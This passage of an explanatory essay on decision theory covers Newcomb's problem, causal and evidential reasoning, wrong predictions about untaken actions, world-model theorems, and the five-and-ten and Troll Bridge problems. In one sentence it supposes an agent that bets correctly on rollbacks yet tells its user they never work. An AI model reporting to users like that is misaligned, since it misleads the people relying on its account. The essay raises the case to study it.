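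Some well-supported indicative conditionals clearly shouldn't guide a choice. In an example from DeRose, Pete is playing a card game and can quit and keep $1,000, or play, which doubles his money if his card is higher than his opponent's and loses it all if his card is lower. An onlooker is certain that Pete won't play if he knows that his card is lower. If the onlooker also learns that Pete has peeked at the other card, he can conclude "if Pete plays, he'll win". This conclusion relies on Pete playing only when he knows that he'll win, so it gives him no reason to play when his card is lower. *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals (2020)* explains such cases with a theory that a conditional requires an inferential connection between its two halves. It concludes that many other indicatives are useful in deliberation, so banning them all would be overkill.

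Bonanno (2020) argues in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* that a much simpler conditional is enough. The *material conditional* "if A, then C" means only "either not A, or C". This is usually a poor reading of "if", because it makes the conditional true whenever A is false. An agent that is sure it won't delete a database would have to accept "if I delete it, profits will double". Bonanno prevents this by requiring a deliberating agent to treat every available action as one it may still take. The agent can then accept the conditional only if profits double in every situation it considers possible where it deletes the database.

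His example is Bob, who wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The right tap is marked "c" and the left tap has no label. Bob thinks "c" means "cold", so he believes the left tap will give hot water and the right tap cold. But "c" stands for *caldo*, which means "hot". He turns the left tap and gets cold water.

Material conditionals explain Bob's choice well, and the choice was sound given his beliefs. But they can't be used to check whether his predictions are accurate. Bob didn't turn the right tap, so "either Bob doesn't turn the right tap, or he gets cold water" is true. His belief about that tap therefore counts as true, even though turning it would have given him hot water. This doesn't refute Bonanno's claim, which is only about how to model deliberation. A tester who wants to know whether Bob is right about both taps needs counterfactuals or chances.

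### Which counterfactuals?

Using counterfactuals instead of indicatives doesn't guarantee the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, asks what makes the predictor reliable. It would be odd to trust her in the actual world but think she is often wrong in very similar possible worlds, so suppose she is right in all the nearby worlds too. In the nearest world where the agent takes one box, she has predicted this and put the million in the opaque box. In the nearest world where the agent takes both, she has predicted this and left the opaque box empty. Gibbard and Harper's own formula then makes taking one box worth $1,000,000 and taking both worth $1,000.

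People can hear such sentences in two ways. Imagine someone who took both boxes and left with $1,000. Gallow observes that many people can accept either of these:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take both, and you would have got nothing.

Causal decision theorists need the reading on which the prediction stays the same. Gallow calls counterfactuals read this way "causal counterfactuals", because they hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. Dorst's argument works against anyone who uses ordinary counterfactuals in the formula without saying what to hold fixed, but not against someone who stipulates the causal reading.

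Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that would break it. With some effort, you could throw your own rock, which would knock the other one aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the result you want, but the window would break without it. You apparently have a reason to throw if agents should do whatever is likely to cause good results, but not if they should choose based on what would happen if they took each option.

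Gallow replies that Hedden's objection confuses two causal relations. Your throw would cause the window to break, which matters for blame. But whether you throw has no *influence* on whether the window breaks, and causal decision theory is about influence. Hedden accepts that every existing version of the theory implies that you shouldn't throw, so his objection applies to a slogan about causing good results rather than to the theory itself.

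He also suggests that causal decision theory would ignore the value of an act done for its own sake, since no act causes itself. Suppose you can take a walk before dinner or sit at home, and dessert is equally likely to be cake or jelly whatever you do. The walk is worth 2 to you, and cake is worth 2 more than jelly. Gallow answers that Lewis's formula assigns value to whole outcomes, which include the act. So walking is worth 4 with cake and 2 with jelly, an average of 3, while staying at home averages 1.

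Gallow's historical evidence is strong. Nearly all the founders of causal decision theory stated it using counterfactuals, and the one exception, Brian Skyrms, accepted a counterfactual version. The remaining dispute is mostly about the name. The rock case still has a practical lesson for evaluating an agent. If a monitoring program is about to restart a failed service, the agent's own restart might revive the service but gain nothing, because the service would have recovered anyway. An accurate prediction of what restarting would do therefore helps the agent choose only if it can also accurately predict what would happen if it left the service alone.

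### When the past settles the choice

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has described bets on which even the causal reading seems to give bad advice. In one that Kment discusses, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything you do. Let $P$ be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that you won't raise your arm. Raising your arm or keeping it down counts as betting on $P$, with these winnings:

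| Action | $P$ is true | $P$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws, so the causal calculation uses the same credence in $P$ for both actions. Raising your arm is worth $11\,Cr(P) - 1$ and keeping it down is worth $11\,Cr(P) - 10$, so raising it comes out \$9 better. But $P$ is false if you raise your arm, so you lose \$1, and true if you keep it down, so you win \$1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that you should keep it down.

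According to Kment, the causal calculation goes wrong by counting the $10, because you know that the past and the laws rule out raising your arm and winning. His rule is to hold fixed the facts that your decision doesn't causally affect, and to evaluate each action on the assumption that those facts allow it. If they allow you to raise your arm, $P$ is false, so raising it is worth −$1. If they allow you to keep it down, determinism makes $P$ true, so keeping it down is worth $1.

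Some philosophers would save the causal formula by changing the counterfactuals. They say that if you had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. Kment agrees that this handles Ahmed's bet, but he constructs a similar bet about the laws for which it gives the wrong answer. (Hedden's third objection also uses a bet about determinism. Gallow answers that counterfactual and causal decision theory give the same advice there if they read the counterfactuals in the same way.)

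Kment's theory combines the two formulas:

$$EU(A) = d\,EU_E(A) + (1-d)\,EU_C(A)$$

where $d$ is the agent's credence that facts outside its influence settle whether it does $A$, given that they allow $A$. The agent works out $EU_E$ on the assumption that those facts do settle it and $EU_C$ on the assumption that they don't. In Newcomb's problem, an agent certain that they settle its choice should take one box, for $990,000 against $11,000. Suppose instead that it is certain they don't, and thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty. It should then take both, for $501,000 against $500,000.

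On Kment's theory, an agent's choice changes abruptly when it becomes certain that facts outside its influence settle what it will do. It then takes one box, but if it believes those facts make one choice only 99.99% likely, it takes both. For software, this would mean that an agent should take one box if it is certain that it runs on a perfectly deterministic machine, but both if a truly random component gave it a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing the opposite. Kment replies that the agent's values jump because the credences they depend on jump. Once the agent is certain that the past settles its choice, assuming that the past allows it to take one box amounts to assuming that the agent does take one box, which is strong evidence that the million is there.

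That explains the jump, but the theory also lets a very small credence in determinism decide the choice. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and trusts the predictor equally whether or not the past settles its choice. Under Kment's formula, it should take one box if its credence that the past settles its choice is above about 0.2%. The threshold is this low because the evidential calculation favours one box by $979,000, while the causal calculation favours two by only $1,000. Few agents could rule out determinism that firmly, so in practice Kment's theory nearly always favours one box.

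### Two tests with different answers

Suppose a tester wants to measure what taking both boxes is worth to a particular program. She could wait until the predictor has filled the boxes, then *override* the program's output and take both, whatever it chose. Or she could *replace* the whole program, before the predictor looks at it, with one that takes both. Assume that the predictor forecasts a program's choice by examining it, that she is right 99% of the time, and that she doesn't anticipate any override. The average winnings are then:

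| Program that the predictor examined | The tester makes it take one box | The tester makes it take both |
|---|---|---|
| A program that chooses one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| A program that chooses both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The effect of overriding the output is the difference between two figures in the same row, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whichever program the predictor examined. The effect of replacing the program is the difference between the top left figure and the bottom right one, because each program then does what it would have chosen anyway. In that case, taking both boxes is worth $979,000 less.

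Both results are correct, and repeating either experiment would only confirm it. An override leaves the prediction unchanged, while a replacement changes what the predictor sees. The difference depends on timing, not on how much code the tester alters. If she installed a new program after the predictor had filled the boxes, the result would be the same as for an override.

Elstein and Williams find the same division in the chances themselves. Before the predictor acts, the chance of an empty box is high given that the agent will take both boxes and low given that it will take one. After the predictor has filled the boxes, that chance no longer depends on what the agent does. They conclude that causal decision theory favours taking both boxes only if the agent uses the chances as they stand just before it chooses.

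The tester therefore has to specify which comparison she wants the agent to predict. An agent that says "taking both boxes will get me $1,000 more" is exactly right under the override test but off by $980,000 under the replacement test. The prediction "programs that take both do $979,000 worse" is right under the replacement test, and an agent can consistently make both predictions.

When the boxes are already filled, causal decision theorists judge the agent's options by the result of the override. Evidential decision theorists use conditional credences, which here give the same figures as replacing the program. Both agree that a developer choosing a program before the predictor looks should install one that takes one box, because doing so makes the million likely to be there.

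The same difference can arise when someone inspects an ordinary agent before trusting it. Suppose a company reviews an agent's code and gives the agent access to the live database only if the reviewers expect it to ask before deleting anything. A tester who forces one unapproved deletion after the agent has access might find that skipping the question saves a minute. If, before the review, she instead installs a program that never asks, the agent will never get access.

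## Why can wrong predictions about untaken actions survive?

Taking an action often produces evidence only about that action, so an agent's predictions about actions it avoids can stay wrong even as its other predictions become very accurate. For example, an agent that underrates rollbacks could discover its mistake by trying a few, but it doesn't try them because it rates them too low.

### One failure can be enough

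Suppose an agent maintains a service and knows from long experience that restarts work 60% of the time. Rollbacks work 70% of the time, but the agent has never tried one. It represents its uncertainty about their success rate with a Beta(2,1) distribution. Under a Beta($a$,$b$) distribution, the predicted probability of success is $a/(a+b)$, so the agent first predicts that a rollback will work with probability 2/3, or about 0.67. This is higher than 0.6, so the agent tries a rollback when the service fails. Each successful rollback adds 1 to $a$, and each failed one adds 1 to $b$.

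This rollback has a 0.3 chance of failing. If it fails, the agent's beliefs become Beta(2,2), and its predicted chance that a rollback will succeed drops to 0.5. If the agent always takes the option it rates highest, it will restart from now on, and restarts provide no evidence about rollbacks. Its prediction therefore stays at 0.5, and each time the service fails, its chance of success is 0.1 lower than if it rolled back.

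A success on the first try doesn't make the agent safe, since later bad luck can have the same effect. If we add up every sequence of results that pushes its prediction below 0.6, the agent has about a 60% chance of abandoning rollbacks sooner or later. (This assumes that it chooses a rollback whenever the two options tie.)

The errors that both last and lead to worse choices are underestimates. If the agent overestimated rollbacks enough to prefer them, it would keep rolling back and learn how often rollbacks work. An overestimate can last only if it is still too low for the agent to choose rollbacks. For example, if the true success rate of rollbacks were 0.2, the prediction of 0.5 would last just as long, but it wouldn't lead the agent to a worse choice.

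This agent gives up on rollbacks too early even by its own estimates, because it ignores what it could learn from trying another. After the failed rollback, another has a 0.5 chance of working, which is 0.1 lower than a restart. If it works, the prediction rises to 0.6, so one more rollback is as likely to work as a restart. That rollback has a 0.6 chance of raising the prediction to 0.67. By giving up 0.1 of an expected success, the agent therefore gets a 0.3 chance of finding an option that it rates 0.067 above restarting. This adds an average of 0.02 expected successes each time the service fails later, so five later failures make up for the initial loss.

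### Beliefs that protect themselves

Planning ahead makes wrong predictions about untaken actions less likely to survive, but some still can. *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows this with a shop that must choose between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. Even if the shop weighs the value of information perfectly, it has some chance of settling permanently on the worse price. After enough bad luck with the better price, another test no longer seems worth the sales it would cost today, because the shop gives less weight to profits in the distant future.

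Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described the same problem in games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about what other players would do in situations that never arise. For example, an agent that expects an administrator to refuse it access may never ask, and so never learn that the administrator would have agreed. Two players can even hold opposite beliefs about how a third would respond, as long as neither gives the third player a turn.

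An agent can keep making wrong predictions about untaken actions even if it rules nothing out. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that gives some credence to every environment a computer could simulate, updates on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. They prove that this can keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy, such as "always restart", by constructing a set of starting credences called a "dogmatic prior".

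Let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, and gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior combines them:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that departing from the policy even once would leave it with zero reward forever. Nothing it observes while following the policy can change that belief, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent values a departure at 0.01 at most. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

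The proof shows that an agent can give the true environment some credence from the start and still never learn what its other actions would do. Nobody would choose the prior used in the proof on purpose, and the proof doesn't show that practical agents get stuck this badly.

### What exploration buys and what it costs

An agent can correct these predictions by exploring, which means sometimes taking actions that don't look best. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that *Thompson sampling* helps. With this method, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. After its one failed rollback, the server agent still has a credence of about 0.35 that rollbacks work more than 60% of the time. Under Thompson sampling it would therefore roll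 back in about 35% of cases, and the results would soon correct its prediction.

Exploration does little harm here because the agent can still restart next time if a rollback fails. But deleting a database that has no backup is permanent. To be 95% confident that a command destroys data less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 trials in a row without a loss. If the true rate is 1%, those trials have a 95% chance of destroying the data at least once.

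Irreversible mistakes also make dogmatic beliefs possible. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reweighting the prior in a suitable way can make any Bayesian agent dogmatic if the environments it considers include ones from which it can't recover. The agent may even be right to fear ruin, but it can't find out without taking the risk.

When an action is not taken, evidence about what it would have led to has to come from something other than a trial. *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) models a reasoner that gives every possible rule a starting weight and drops the rules that events refute. People can know that a hand put in the fire would burn without trying it, because the rule "objects put in the fire burn" has held up in many tests. Rules about what would happen without gravity have never been tested, so they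 all keep their arbitrary starting weights. The question of whether a government rescue of the bank Lehman Brothers would have helped in 2008 falls between these two cases, because there are earlier financial crises to compare but none is quite the same.

An agent that has never deleted a live database can learn what deletion would do from other people's records or from trials on a copy. But the copy may differ from the live system in a way that changes the result.

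### Models that mistake their own actions for evidence

Some agents predict the results of their own actions badly because they learned by imitation. Developers train a language model to predict text that people wrote, and can then let it act by doing whatever it predicts a person would do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to show what can go wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show only the box chosen and what was in it.

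The model correctly learns that whoever opens a box finds the prize. When it plays for itself, it can't see where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{opens box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{opens box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A model can make wrong predictions about its own actions when it learns from people who had information it lacks. Suppose those people knew which of two boxes held a prize and which held a frog, so they always opened the one with the prize. The model then predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opens, but half the time it finds the frog. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen in a language model. Asked who wrote a research paper, the model guesses "Maxwell". The people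 whose text it learned from usually knew the author when they wrote a name, so the model treats its own answer as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the mistake with more confidence.

Ortega and colleagues correct this error by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about their causes. This requires knowing what causes what, because if someone placed the prize in whichever box the model chose, the choice would be a good reason to expect a prize. The error also disappears if the model can see everything the expert saw.

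Douglas and colleagues add a related error, in which a model predicts that its own later actions will be poor. Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so most winners started with a heart. When developers ask the model to play like a winner, it starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in both later rounds and win every time.

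A larger model with more records of the same players would make the same mistake, since it already predicts those players correctly. What helps is retraining the model on its own games:

| Games used for training | Wins after starting with a diamond | Wins after starting with a heart | Chance that the trained model starts with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| First model | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
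| Second model | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Third model | 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Retraining also corrects the error about the boxes, because the model's own games include frogs. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, and they show the improvement in small models playing simple games. They suggest this effect helps explain why language models become better assistants when developers train them further on their own outputs.

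Retraining corrects only predictions about actions that the model takes. The model in the table still sometimes chooses diamonds. If it always chose the more likely card, it would start every game with a heart, and its own records would never include what happens after a diamond.

### How wrong can a good chooser be?

An agent that handles only one task can be badly wrong about the actions it rejects. Handling many tasks leaves less room for error, because an action that is useless for one goal may be essential for another. Google DeepMind researchers formalized this in two theorems.

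In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision and keeps its regret low when its environment changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To judge their risks without retraining, she needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Their theorem assumes that the agent keeps its regret low under every *local intervention*, meaning a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the others, and every random mixture of such changes. Anyone who knew what the agent would do in all these cases could reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. When the regret is small, the error in that model grows in proportion to it.

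Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead. They assume that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment, that the environment's rules don't change, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent always acts the same way given the same history and goal, and for every goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

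$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a rollback that works 70% of the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.22 when $n$ is 11 and at most 0.07 when $n$ is 101.

The proof uses bets. Suppose the agent's goal is to roll back 20 times and achieve one of two results: at most $k$ successes, or more than $k$. Its first move commits it to one of them. If rollbacks work 70% of the time, a perfect agent bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 13 or less and on "at most $k$" when $k$ is 14 or more. Its switch at 14 out of 20 reveals the 70% success rate. An agent that put the chance at 10% would switch at $k = 2$, betting that at most 2 of the 20 rollbacks would work, and would almost certainly lose.

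The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the trap described earlier. This agent performs rollbacks because some of its goals require them, so they aren't an untaken action. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But those agents had learned from records of random actions, which amounts to a lot of exploration.

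*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The extension relies on goals that refer to the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may achieve them perfectly without an accurate model of how the hidden states change.

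In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents cannot be expected to be competent at every goal. They prove that a common kind of agent, which chooses actions by a fixed rule from the current state and goal, cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for goals of every length unless it is perfect. They instead derive guarantees for individual transitions, which fits their observation that agents often succeed with "a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics". Their procedure for certifying a transition requires the transition's true probability as an input, so a tester would have to find that separately.

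### What the theorems leave free

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with its next step doesn't need to know any of the probabilities. It can choose perfectly if it knows which action is best, even if it doesn't know how good any of them is. The agent in the first section was in this position while restarts were free, and it chose the best action even though its figure for rollbacks was wrong.

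Wrong predictions about rare outcomes can also survive. If an action destroys data once in 1,000 uses, the bound for $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ allows an error of nearly 0.005. The agent's choices could then be consistent with any probability from zero to more than five times the true one. The theorem doesn't cover irreversible outcomes, because it assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the disasters that an agent also can't safely learn about by trial.

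The 2024 theorem doesn't cover features that have no influence on the agent's utility, or rare, finely balanced cases in which a feature influences utility without ever changing the best choice. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as making a diagnosis, whereas this section is about predictions of what an agent's own actions would cause. Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction can be removed, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

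Both theorems show that the agent's pattern of choices contains the information, but not that the agent consults it or could report it. For example, an agent could bet correctly on whether rollbacks will work and still tell its user that they never do.

A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave one account of what it can leave out in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call a model *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of ways to value states, if planning with either the model or the environment gives the same values one step ahead.

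Suppose a rollback has a 0.6 chance of restoring the service with yesterday's settings, a 0.1 chance of restoring it with today's, and a 0.3 chance of failing. If the agent values either kind of restoration at 100 and failure at 0, a model that swaps the 0.6 and the 0.1 still gives the rollback its correct value of 70. The error doesn't affect the agent's decisions until someone asks it to preserve today's settings.

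As the sets of policies and valuations grow, fewer models remain value equivalent to the environment, until only the true one is left. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' result that more demanding goals require a more accurate model. The set of policies matters as much as the set of goals, because if no policy in the set ever rolls the service back, a value-equivalent model can predict anything about rollbacks.

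## What happens when an agent can foresee its own choice?

An agent can keep making wrong predictions about actions it doesn't take if it gets no evidence against them. Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works, and so doesn't need evidence, can make such mistakes if it also knows its own program. It may be able to work out what it will do before it does it. It then has to predict the results of actions it knows it won't take, and ordinary reasoning about those actions can lead to badly wrong predictions.

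### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with an easy choice. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever amount the agent picks. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

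One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. In fact, if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It seems obvious that if there is a proof of a sentence, the sentence is true. Löb's theorem says that a logical system can establish this about a particular sentence only if it can also prove the sentence itself. With $\Box X$ for "X is provable", the theorem is

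$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

So to prove P, it is enough to prove that a proof of P would make P true. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a proof of P exists.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it. P ranks the $5 above the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
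4. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if A, then C" is true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
5. So a proof of P would make P true. The agent knows its own program, so it can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove P. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. They call the general problem *spurious counterfactuals*, and it also affects agents that don't use proofs. The agent has made no logical error, and P is a true material conditional, like Bob's belief about the hotel tap he didn't turn. But P is wrong by $10 as a prediction of what taking the $10 bill would pay. Bonanno's safeguard against such conditionals doesn't work here, because this agent knows enough about itself to rule out taking the $10.

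The false prediction is more self-reinforcing than the server agent's low estimate for rollbacks was. The server agent needed bad luck to arrive at its estimate, and a few more rollbacks would have corrected it. Here the agent takes the $5 because of the prediction, and taking the $5 makes P true. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching longer.

Comparing possible worlds doesn't help either. Logic determines what a fixed program does with fixed inputs, so there is no possible world in which this program picks the $10. The agent needs a way to reason about a logical impossibility, which most accounts of counterfactuals don't provide.

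A different search order can prevent the error in this simple case. Suppose the agent looks at short proofs first and accepts the first one it finds about what both actions pay. It will soon prove that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $10, and it will take the $10. But if a programmer rewrites the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the proof of these true payoffs gets longer, while the length of the spurious proof hardly changes. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

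People seem to choose well without any of this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". That prediction is odd but harmless, because it only counts against the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant use the $5-or-$10 example to show that nobody has fully explained how an agent should work out the consequences of its actions, even when it knows everything about its world. They aren't worried that future machines will fail by proving things about themselves.

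### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that uses conditional probabilities runs into a similar fault. If it is certain that it won't take action $A$, then $P(A) = 0$, and the probability of any outcome $B$ given $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the fraction meaningful, but the answer can still be useless. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but a damaged agent would have many other problems too.

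Suppose the right-hand path is worth 10 to a healthy agent and the left-hand path is worth 0. One time in a million, a ray hits the agent, sends it right and makes the trip worth −1,000. The agent goes right for any other reason only one time in a billion. If it learned that it was going right, it should be 99.9% sure that a ray had hit it, so the expected value conditional on going right is about −999. So it goes left, and healthy trips to the right stay rare. The conditional probabilities correctly describe what going right would reveal about the agent, but they don't predict where the path would lead if a healthy agent took it.

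### Three ways to keep an action open

Researchers have tried to stop agents from becoming too sure of their own choices with the *chicken rule*, which makes an agent take any action as soon as it proves that it won't take it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove from the world's code that taking the $10 pays $10. If it also proves P, the claim that taking the $10 pays nothing, it can conclude that it won't take the $10. The chicken rule then makes it take the $10, so P is false. Since a proof of P would no longer make P true, Löb's theorem doesn't apply. If the agent's logic is consistent, the rule is never triggered, because the agent can't prove that it won't do something and then do it.

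Random exploration gives a probabilistic agent the same protection. If the agent takes every action with some small probability, all its conditional probabilities are defined and eventually rest on experience. But the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, because it could then treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Exploration can be disastrous when mistakes are permanent. Even when every action is harmless, it can mislead the agent, because it shows what happens when the agent takes an action *unpredictably*, which may differ from what happens when the agent takes it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A random theft might turn out well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't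 foresee it or would excuse it as a freak event, but an agent with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version of this fault based on Newcomb's problem. To illustrate with figures added here, suppose the agent takes and keeps either a $5 or a $10 bill, and also gets $100 if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't foresee exploration. Whenever the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, so in its records, taking the $10 earns $5 more. It learns to take the $10 almost every time, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent ends up with $10 instead of $105.

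A third remedy is to let forecasters compete. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including ones it hasn't yet proved or refuted. It runs a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on the claims, and it uses the prices as its probabilities. Traders that forecast well get richer and so influence the prices more. An agent could use such a market to forecast the reward from each action.

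But a bet about what an action would pay is settled only if the agent takes that action. *Two Major Obstacles* describes a trader that starts with most of the money. It bets correctly on what taking the $5 would pay, and falsely that taking the $10 would pay less. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes the $5, so the correct bet is settled and the false one is cancelled. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

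A commenter suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Another replied that this wouldn't hurt the bad trader. That trader loses money only if the agent sometimes *takes* the $10, regardless of whether the market expects the agent to take it, so the market still needs exploration.

### The Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, whose results are all due to Sam Eisenstat, tests these remedies with a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for wading through the stream instead.

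Consider an agent that uses probabilities and the chicken rule. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses. If it gives *not* crossing a probability of 0, it stays off the bridge. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected value, and it stays off if they tie. Its probabilities respect logic, so it is certain of anything it can prove. The troll regards the chicken rule as a dumb reason, and blows up the bridge if that rule is why the agent crosses. The agent can now reason about itself:

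1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose that I cross anyway. I can't have crossed because it looked better than the stream, since I would have expected −10. So the chicken rule made me cross.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

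The agent becomes certain that the bridge will blow up, so it wades through the stream. If it had been 99% confident that it would cross for a good reason, it would have valued crossing at 9.8. But it ignores the odds and would stay off the bridge even if it lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion.

Random exploration fails in the same way if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. The post doesn't include the proof for that case. A simple learner that explores but doesn't reason about proofs does better. The troll can punish its experiments, but a learner that starts out expecting the bridge to be safe will cross on purpose and keep crossing.

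Designers need the chicken rule or something like it to protect agents from the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, but such a rule exposes agents to the proof about the bridge.

Some commenters doubted that the agent's reasoning is wrong. One considered an agent that acts only on proofs, facing a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. To cross, the agent would first have to prove that crossing is safe, and so that its own logic is consistent. A consistent system of this kind can't prove that. So if the agent crosses, its logic must be inconsistent and the troll will blow up the bridge, which means the agent should not cross.

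Abram Demski, who defended the example in the comments, accepted that this might be sane for an agent that can't take risks, but thought it absurd for one that can weigh probabilities. He compared it to a mistake in chess. A player sees that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves, but then thinks, "Only bad players endanger their queen, and a bad player would bungle the next three moves, so this move will fail." She is treating the move as evidence that she plays badly before working out whether the move is good.

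Another commenter suggested that the agent's conditional is the right one for an onlooker to use, rather than the agent. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. The agent is still deciding, so it needs to know what crossing would cause. Learning that Nixon pressed the button differs from supposing that he had in the same way.

### Two theories, and a bet against one of them

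In 2021 Demski set out his own position in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* by contrasting two theories he rejects. On the *inferential theory*, an agent should reason about a possible action exactly as it would about new information. This idea underlies evidential decision theory, and Demski rejects it because it gives the wrong answer in the Troll Bridge problem.

On the *subjective theory*, there is no single correct set of counterfactuals, just as there is no single correct set of starting credences. There are only rules of coherence. Demski's minimal rule is

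$$C(A \mid B) \,\&\, B \;\to\; A$$

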